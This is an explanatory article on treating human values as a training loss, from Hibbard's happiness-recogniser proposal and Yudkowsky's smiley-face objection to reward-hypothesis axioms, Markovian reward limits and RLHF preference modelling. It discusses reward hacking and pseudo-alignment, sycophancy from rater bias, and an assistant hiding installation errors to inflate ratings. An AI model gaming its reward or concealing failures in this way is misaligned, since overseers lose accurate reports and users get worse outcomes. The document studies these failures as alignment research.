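# Specifying Human Values as a Training Loss Function

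## What a loss function is and how values were first proposed as one

In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that scores a model's output during training, with lower scores for better outputs. Training uses this score to adjust the model. A long-standing idea in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, is to use human values as the loss function. Designers would write down what people value, or have a machine learn it from examples of human judgment, and then train a system until it scored well. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published an early version of the idea in 2001, and the dispute it started is still a good guide to what the idea requires.

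### Training with a loss and with a reward

A neural network's parameters are a large set of numbers that determine its output for each input. Programmers specify an objective and a learning algorithm that adjusts the parameters to better meet it, rather than setting the parameters by hand (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*).

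Suppose the task is to tell from a photograph whether a person is smiling. Someone has gone through a pile of photographs and attached a label to each, which is the recorded answer that the model's output has to match. The model takes in a photograph with the label "smile" and returns a probability for "smile" and another for "no smile". The usual loss for a task like this is cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the labelled answer:

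loss = −ln p

If the model gave "smile" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36, and if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The loss is zero when the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Gradient descent uses the loss to adjust the model. For each parameter, it calculates how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, then it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a model's last operation converts a raw score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), a probability of 0.1 corresponds to z = −2.20. The slope of the loss with respect to z is p − 1, or −0.9, so raising z lowers the loss. A step of 0.9 takes z to −1.30, which raises the probability to 0.21 and cuts the loss from 2.30 to 1.54. In a real network, z depends on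 millions or billions of parameters, and the algorithm calculates the slope for each of them repeatedly, using many photographs.

This arithmetic refers only to labels, so if the labeller mistook a grimace for a smile, the same step pushes the network towards classifying grimaces as smiles.

Reinforcement learning deals with the many tasks for which nobody can supply the correct answer in advance, but a person or program can score what happens. In place of a label it uses a reward, a number attached to an action or outcome, with higher being better. The trained system is a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions, and the usual objective is the expected return, the total reward that the policy collects on average. A minus sign in front of the expected return makes it a loss, so the two vocabularies are largely interchangeable. One practical difference is that a policy's actions help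 determine what it meets next and what the reward function has to score, whereas a photograph classifier has no influence over which photographs it receives.

A reward is usually based on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum to stop hitting the furniture connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba started driving backwards. Front-bumper contact was a fair proxy for collisions only while the robot drove forwards.

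### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) was dissatisfied with rules as a way to keep intelligent machines safe. The best-known such rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard thought that laws are inevitably ambiguous and take judgment to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought it better to intervene in how machines learn. Any learner needs something that reinforces some behaviours and discourages others, and he wrote that emotions do this in humans. Designers could therefore choose a machine's emotions, and he wanted the primary one to be unconditional love for all humans.

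His plan had two stages. Engineers would first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced the complex machines' behaviour positively and unhappiness reinforced it negatively. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and use the predictions as values, along with measures such as health and wealth.

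The first stage of Hibbard's proposal trains a recogniser on labels, and the second trains a policy with the recogniser's output as its reward. Companies now train chatbots in a similar way, using a network fitted to people's judgments of text instead of a happiness detector.

Hibbard's three-page column specified no algorithm, but he saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever one needs her. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interests.

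### The smiley-face objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter that he circulated in 2006. He asked whether a network trained on pictures of smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class, and whether a superintelligence with that network as its values would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

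In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky's smiley-face example assumed a poor implementation. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognisers more accurate than people, and tiny smiley-faces would certainly not fool them. In a later statement, *Reply to AIRisk*, he called the example contradictory because the machine was intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

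Yudkowsky (2006) answered Hibbard's first message within a day. He argued that the machine is its code, not something separate that can review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. Early in its development, the machine cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so trainers never correct it for making them, and by the time it can, correction is too late. He added that "fooled" is a judgment from the programmers' point of view, based on how far the outcome is from the one they intended.

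Later in the correspondence he distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as someone wishes. Any competent system can tell a molecular smiley-face from a smiling person, because the two differ. Whether both count as "smile" is a separate question, and the answer is not in the images. In his message of 15 June 2006, Hibbard accepted the distinction but denied that it undermined his position. He replied that humans broadly agree about classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine reinforced for agreeing with them will learn to classify as they do.

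By then Hibbard had also changed the design. In a 2004 paper, he proposed two interacting learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. The other would learn behaviour, reinforced by the happiness that the first process recognised. In a message of 7 June 2006, Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired recogniser of 2001 but kept collective long-term human happiness as the basic value. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

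The charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks, at least against the 2001 design, in which the recogniser and the general intelligence are separate components and engineers finish the recogniser first. The complete machine could distinguish a molecular smiley-face from a happy person while its recogniser still rewarded the smiley-face. Yudkowsky made the same point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that raw cognitive power does not intrinsically prevent this outcome. The 2004 design partly answers the objection because its recogniser keeps learning, but it learns from expressions of human agreement, which a capable machine can influence.

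### What the proposal takes for granted

The two men argued about several things at once. Hibbard's plan works only if the labels are right, the recogniser extends correctly to cases that nobody labelled, and its score is safe to maximise. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Labels come from people looking at faces or listening to voices. A labeller will mistake some polite smiles for happiness and miss some contentment behind a blank expression, and even an accurate label records only how someone appeared at one moment. Hibbard's appeal to consensus helps correct individual mistakes but not those that most people share. The labels may also be provisional because, as Yudkowsky argued, a person might want to relabel the original examples after learning more or thinking longer.

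In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) contributed most on how a learned rule extends to new cases. He imagined a training set with three smiles as positive examples and various frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine later encounters a fourth smile, some galaxies and some molecular smiley-faces. One rule counts the smiley-faces as smiles, another excludes them, and both fit every training label. The number of such rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. Which rule a learning method settles on depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others, and this may not match what the labeller had in mind.

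He illustrated this with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about a US Army network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Quanta Magazine describes a researcher who was suspicious of a classifier's good results and found that it was using how long each image file took to open, because the different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times.

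Hibbard's confidence has held up well on ordinary images, and current systems easily distinguish photographs of people from drawings of faces. As he said, humans do arrive at shared classifications, so some learning process can produce them, but this does not show that a particular training run will. The labels also give no guidance on some cases. In Yudkowsky's example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not settle whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody who labelled them would have had to consider the question.

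The assumption about maximising is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when the recogniser makes no mistakes. Yudkowsky asked his readers to suppose that Hibbard had succeeded, and that the machine's concept covered exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work. Once it had advanced technology of its own, it could fix a face in a permanent smile and make copies, each of which would count as a real smile by Hibbard's standard. Smiles were a proxy for happiness, and the connection held only while the machine had to please people to get them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimises it.

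Maximising also makes errors of extension more harmful. When a classifier sorts incoming photographs, few of them happen to fall in its blind spots. A policy that maximises the classifier's score searches for whatever scores highest, and can find those blind spots. A classifier that errs on one photograph in a million would be excellent for sorting pictures but could still be a poor target for a powerful optimiser.

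Hibbard responded by adding conditions. In his message of 7 June he asked Yudkowsky to test the idea against a machine that counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people, that averages happiness so as not to favour a larger or smaller population, and that gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The conditions do block the particular outcomes they were written to prevent, and Hibbard was entitled to ask for an argument against his best version, but Yudkowsky did not give a detailed one. Hibbard conceded that he thought a proof of perpetual friendliness impossible and that "more likely" was about the best that could be achieved. The galaxy of smiley-faces is a thought experiment that Yudkowsky never derived from a specific algorithm. It is good evidence that the plan has gaps, but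 much weaker evidence about what outcomes those gaps would produce.

In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Yudkowsky restated his case against the belief that a simple design would be enough. He still supported machines learning from people, and in the abstract of the short version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he recommended detailed learning of human values as a basis for further reflection.

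### Outer and inner alignment

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both assumed, with little discussion, that once engineers had hard-wired the recogniser, the machine would pursue the recogniser's score. Hubinger and colleagues later introduced terms for discussing whether a machine would do so.

Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, the base optimiser. The base objective is the criterion by which it selects among possible models, in this setting the loss or the expected return. The trained model is itself an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Such a model is called a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that performed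 well.

The outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, and the inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is the usual reference for both terms, and a later survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), takes its formal definitions from it. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Outer Alignment*, by markovial, Pace and Dakara, gives "reward misspecification" as another name for the outer problem and cautions that even experienced researchers often cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart.

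Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors therefore collects the same reward as one that heads for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the door-seeking agent still finds a door, while the other navigates just as competently to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the door-seeking agent robustly aligned and the other pseudo-aligned.

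In both the maze and Yudkowsky's set of smiles, two rules fit all the training data. In the smile example, the recogniser that supplies the reward is wrong about the new cases. The maze's reward function is right about every door, including the blue ones, but the agent has learned a different target. For Hibbard's machine, outer alignment would mean that the recogniser's score matched the human happiness he wanted to promote, and inner alignment would mean that the machine trained on that score ended up pursuing it.

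## Whether one number can express what a person values

Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, but training with a loss or a reward requires one. Outer alignment is possible only if some such number would be correct. Disagreement between people makes a correct number harder to find, but even a single person's values pose a difficulty.

### The reward hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume that one number can express any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that an agent receives over time.

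In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which a numerical reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does. Because outcomes are uncertain, the ordering also covers probability distributions over histories. They proved that a reward attached to single steps reproduces such an ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms, and they formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

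Four of the axioms come from the utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Together they guarantee a utility function, which gives each history a score such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score.

Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two prospects or to be indifferent between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Such a person might reasonably rank neither option above the other and still deny that they are equally good, which completeness does not allow.

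Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar violates this requirement. In a long series of cups, each with one more grain than the last, the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next but strongly prefers the first cup to the thousandth.

Independence requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, they should also prefer a coin flip that gives them an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives them a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The economist Maurice Allais described a well-known exception. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of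 $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair produces the second pair, so switching violates independence.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in someone's ranking, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. If A is saving a pound on a purchase, B is paying full price and C is the death of one's child, many parents would say they would refuse the gamble at any odds. Yet the same parents will drive their children across town to a cheaper shop, accepting a small risk of a fatal crash, which suggests that their refusal is less absolute than they think.

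Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If the same first step precedes two possible futures, it may shrink the person's preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse it. When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues as h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. Promises break this axiom. Someone who would rather stay at home this evening may prefer to go out if they promised a friend a visit, so an earlier step has reversed a later preference.

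Psychologists have documented many ways human choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person may pursue a well-ordered goal badly. This is a fair answer for the coffee drinker, and perhaps for those who switch in Allais's example, since they might revise their choices on reflection. It does not address the promise or emigration examples, where the person could understand the axiom and still reject what it requires.

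### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

The standard reward in reinforcement learning is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with such a reward. They considered three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

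One example is a robot on a grid with the instruction "always move the same direction". The robot can choose any direction as long as it keeps to it. The robot's state is its cell, so the reward can depend on the cell and the move but not on how the robot got there.

The trouble is easiest to see where two straight paths cross. Suppose that the robot can enter the centre of a three-by-three grid from the left, by moving right, or from below, by moving up. Let a and b be the rewards for those two entering moves, and let e and n be the rewards for leaving the centre to the right and upwards. The discount γ scales down the second reward. The four possible routes then earn:

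- right, right: a + γe
- up, up: b + γn
- right, up: a + γn
- up, right: b + γe

The rewards for the two straight routes add up to a + b + γ(e + n), and so do the rewards for the two routes that turn. So no choice of the four rewards can rank both straight routes above both turning ones. Preferring both straight routes breaks the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, because the better leaving move then depends on the entering move.

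Abel and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm that, for a fully known, finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

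Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three kinds of task that designers often care about. They note that if a task is defined by one desired policy with a fixed action for each state, some reward always makes that policy optimal. But training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so they also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

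Their first result is that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on several separate rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Such a reward therefore cannot represent the preferences of the mother in Hibbard's model, who attends to whichever child needs her most. Suppose one policy is expected to give her two children 10 and 0 units of well-being, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 each. She would choose the third, but whatever positive weights a designer puts on the two children, at least one of the unequal policies scores higher. By the same theorem, a single reward cannot reproduce rankings that give one objective absolute priority, or most of those that maximise one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

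The second result is about risk. A cautious person may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markovian reward can represent it across all conceivable histories when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and a reward based only on the current step cannot reflect that.

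They call the third kind of task modal, because it depends on what an agent could do as well as what it does. "You should always be able to return to the start" is an example. For any one environment, a designer can list the cells from which return is possible and penalise the others, but no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Listing the cells also requires knowing the environment in advance, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

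### Scoring whole histories

Some of these failures disappear if the score may depend on everything that has happened so far.

| What the designer wants | Reward on single steps | Score on whole histories |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to one direction, or keep a promise | No | Yes |
| Avoid risk by scoring the square root of the total | No | Yes |
| Do best for the child with the worst expected result | No | No |
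| Give one value absolute priority over another | No | No |
| Always be able to return to the start | Only for a known environment | Only for a known environment |

Scoring whole histories doesn't resolve the mother's case, because she cares about expected results. If she tosses a coin to choose between the policy that favours one child and the policy that favours the other, each child can expect 5, and she prefers the toss to either policy alone. A score on histories gives the toss the average of the two policies' scores, which can't be higher than both. Absolute priority violates continuity, and using a longer record doesn't change that. The instruction about returning fails because a robot that has just walked through a door has the same history whether or not the door has locked behind it, so a score on histories can't distinguish the two situations.

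Where a score on histories does work, turning it into rewards is simple in theory. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility without it. When these rewards are added up along a history, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole. However, the agent, or whoever rewards it, may need to remember the entire history. A robot with four possible moves has more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A designer who knows which part of the past matters can have the robot track only that part. In the grid, adding the last move to the robot's state is enough, which turns nine cells into at most 36 combinations of cell and direction.

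Learning such a score from a person is harder still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples more than oranges would explain these purchases. A function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence would explain them equally well, but it would be useless for predicting what the person would want next. Even if a machine had the correct utility function, it might be too hard to compute or maximise, as many are.

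Designers can also score a whole policy with a single number. Skalse and Abate suggest estimating the expected total for each objective, combining the totals with a smooth function, and adjusting the policy to raise the result. A smoothed version of the mother's rule fits this scheme, so a training loss can express more than a reward can. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found none that could both express everything the others could and be optimised easily with the techniques of the time.

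### Options that a person does not rank

All these devices still assume that the person has a complete ranking to express, which some philosophers deny. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argued that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not exhaust the ways in which two things can compare. In her sense, two options are on a par when they are comparable but none of those three relations holds between them. Any two numbers stand in one of these relations, so a utility function can represent neither parity nor incomparability.

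A small improvement to one option helps to distinguish parity from indifference. Suppose the would-be emigrant ranks neither country above the other, and the foreign employer then adds $100 to the salary. If the options had been exactly equal, the $100 would decide the choice, but most people would remain undecided. A sceptic can answer that one option was better all along and the person did not know which. The test cannot rule this out, but it does show that treating every hesitation as a tie misdescribes what people report.

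Defenders of completeness usually reply that the emigrant must still stay or go, and that an observer can represent the choice by a ranking. They add that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Someone who ranks neither country above the other might give up the improved foreign offer for the place at home, then give that up for the original foreign offer, and finish $100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's answer, which is to refuse any option worse than one already turned down. Following that rule prevents the loss, so rationality does not obviously require people to close the gap.

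A stronger version of the reply is that if the comparisons a person does make are coherent, a designer can often extend them to a complete ranking without contradicting any of them. A system trained on that ranking would never choose an option the person considers worse than an available alternative, which is enough for many purposes.

However, the extension adds comparisons that the person never made, and a capable system would act on them consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such a system might steer people towards careers or social arrangements that it ranks higher, even though those people have not yet formed a preference. A system that fills in a missing comparison the same way for every user pushes them all in one direction, whereas an emigrant who picks a country on impulse makes an arbitrary choice about only one life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer representations that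 show where a comparison is missing, such as several scores side by side or a range instead of a single value, so that the system can leave the decision to the person.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) accepts that a system must eventually select one policy, but he sees only three ways to do so, all bad. The system can weigh the values against each other, which brings back the common measure that Berlin denied. It can choose arbitrarily, which Spizzirri regards as giving up the claim to alignment. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical at scale. His objection to arbitrary choice seems too strong. If neither option is worse than the other, choosing either goes against none of the person's values, as long as the system does not turn the choice into a standing policy that shapes what people come to want.

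In a sense, the reply also proves too little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that with no restriction on the utility function, any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. Being able to describe a choice with a ranking after somebody has made it does not help a designer decide beforehand what to reward.

### Reasons, change and undefined values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a further objection, which would hold even if everyone's preferences were complete. People usually prefer one thing to another for reasons, such as its honesty or its beauty, and a utility function records the order of their preferences without the reasons. A designer who knows only the order has little basis for extending it to unfamiliar cases. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options under separate concepts, weighs those evaluations against each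 other where possible, and then decides. In a narrow task, people are often willing to do the weighing, and a single reward may then work well, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one reward would work for everything a person cares about.

Spizzirri objects to fixing any such function in advance. The danger, he argues, is closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match its actual processing. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, and the specification does not settle which, because the developers did not need the distinction when they wrote it.

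A defender of the single number can answer that a ranking of whole histories may include some in which people change their minds. The function could favour those in which the system consults people and follows their revised judgment. This answer has force because a fixed formula can refer to a process that changes. But the designers still have to specify what counts as proper consultation, and Spizzirri's example of consent shows how they can get this wrong: users may approve of actions because they have come to trust an assistant whose training favoured winning their trust. Spizzirri does not claim to prove that every fixed specification must fail, and he considers them often adequate for bounded tools under outside monitoring.

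These arguments depend on researchers having some account of values in mind when they choose an objective. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and concluded that 79% neither defined nor described values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. These figures are rough, partly because pairs of annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, modestly better than chance (kappa 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also began with four influential papers, most of them about learning from human preferences, and grew through the papers that cited them, so it was bound to contain many that rely on preferences.

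Even without a definition of value, a person who judges one outcome better than another has to compare them in some respect. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Chang's remark that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball and has to be greater in something, such as mass or length. Similarly, a person asked which of two answers is better has to choose the respect for themselves, such as accuracy, kindness or usefulness, and a record of the preferred answer alone does not show which one they chose.

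## What human labels record and what they leave out

In chatbot training, a human label is usually a comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The label does not record how much better it is. Engineers use a statistical model of how people choose to turn many such labels into a reward, and the reward is wrong where people choose differently from what the model assumes.

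### From comparisons to a policy

The standard statistical model is Bradley–Terry, from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can be any number, gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

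Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores from people's choices. Engineers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number for a whole answer, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The loss for one comparison is

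loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

This loss is the same cross-entropy used for the smile classifier, with the rater's choice as the label. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent pushes harder, moving the two scores towards each other. Over many comparisons of the same pair, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose it. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so the scores rank the answers without indicating whether any of them is good.

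Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this loss in the second of its three stages:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels now come from people, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons.
3. The chatbot, now the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score higher.

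The last stage normally penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes the objective as the expected reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

The scores measure what people value only if the raters see everything that matters and their choices all reflect one underlying scale. Any choices that depart from the scale must be random errors, which become rarer as the options get further apart on it.

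### Errors and disagreement

Raters make errors. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the labellers agreed with each other on 72% of two-way comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and on about 95% after discussing them.

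Random errors do less harm than these figures suggest, and they carry information. People sometimes pick the answer they like less, but rarely when their preference is strong, so the frequency of these errors indicates the strength of the preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that enough repeated comparisons from one person who errs this way would reveal their utilities up to a constant. Errors that raters share are more damaging. For instance, many people favour answers that agree with them, which encourages the flattery known as sycophancy in deployed chatbots.

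Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that 60% of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40% gain 3 from B and nothing from A. The average gain is 0.6 from A and 1.2 from B. If everyone always picks the answer that helps them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone A, which produces half the average gain of giving everyone B. Because the reward model has only one score for each answer, it fits the minority's choices as if they were random errors by a single rater.

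Less reliable raters would have produced a better result. If users make errors as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with their gains as the scores, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority picks B 95% of the time, so B wins 54% of the comparisons. If the same users choose more carefully, as though each gain were twice as large, A wins again with 53%. Anyone who doubts that gains to different people can be measured in the same unit may also doubt that B is better, but training still favors one answer because the loss counts every choice equally.

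Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave out information that poorer students badly need. Hidden context can also come from the instructions, as when engineers pool ratings from people told to judge helpfulness with ratings from people told to judge harmlessness.

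Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that under hidden context a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Raters can therefore gain influence by misreporting what they prefer, a known defect of Borda count. The ranking can also differ from a ranking by average utility, even when most raters choose the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. They also proved that any deterministic method that uses only comparisons of this kind will rank average utilities wrongly for some population.

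How much can this cost? Gölz and colleagues measure the cost by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably each user picks the better option. With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

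(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 at β = 5, where a user picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The proof uses a small minority that gains 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, and a large majority that gains a little from every answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so the special answer can't be identified from the data even though it is about 2.5 times as valuable on average.

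RLHF can do much worse than this bound. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which nearly all the comparisons involve one popular answer, so the reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two rarer answers in the wrong order. The reference model almost never gives the popular answer, and the limit on KL divergence prevents the policy from shifting to it, which leaves only the two misranked answers. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by looking for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and its distortion matches the lower bound exactly. These results are worst cases over invented populations, so they show how badly a method can fail but don't measure the distortion of any existing chatbot.

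### What raters cannot see

A rater often judges work after seeing only part of it. For example, an assistant might run hundreds of commands on a user's computer and leave only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who reads each log, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the log that suggests the better result on average.

In one example, an assistant has to install software and can suppress the error messages. To see how the incentive arises, suppose that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. An honest attempt is then worth 0.5 on average, and an attempt with the errors suppressed is worth 0.

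The rater can see when the attempt succeeds, but a log that doesn't mention the software could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values such a log at −0.6. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 2.7, well above the honest attempt's 0.5, so training favours suppressing them. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

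Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. The definition does not require intent. An overly suspicious rater creates a different incentive. If a successful installation normally prints no message, but the rater takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped it, the assistant gets a higher rating for printing a long log that the user does not want. This is overjustification, in which the policy reduces the rater's underestimate but performs worse.

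Their main theorem is that RLHF produces at least one of the two when events fully determine what the rater sees and training finds a policy that looks best to the rater but is not the best. A policy's apparent score is its true score plus the rater's overestimate minus the rater's underestimate. So if a policy is worse than the best one but looks better, its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller than the best policy's.

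### Means recorded as ends

A rater who sees everything may still choose something for what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and is looking after her health. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

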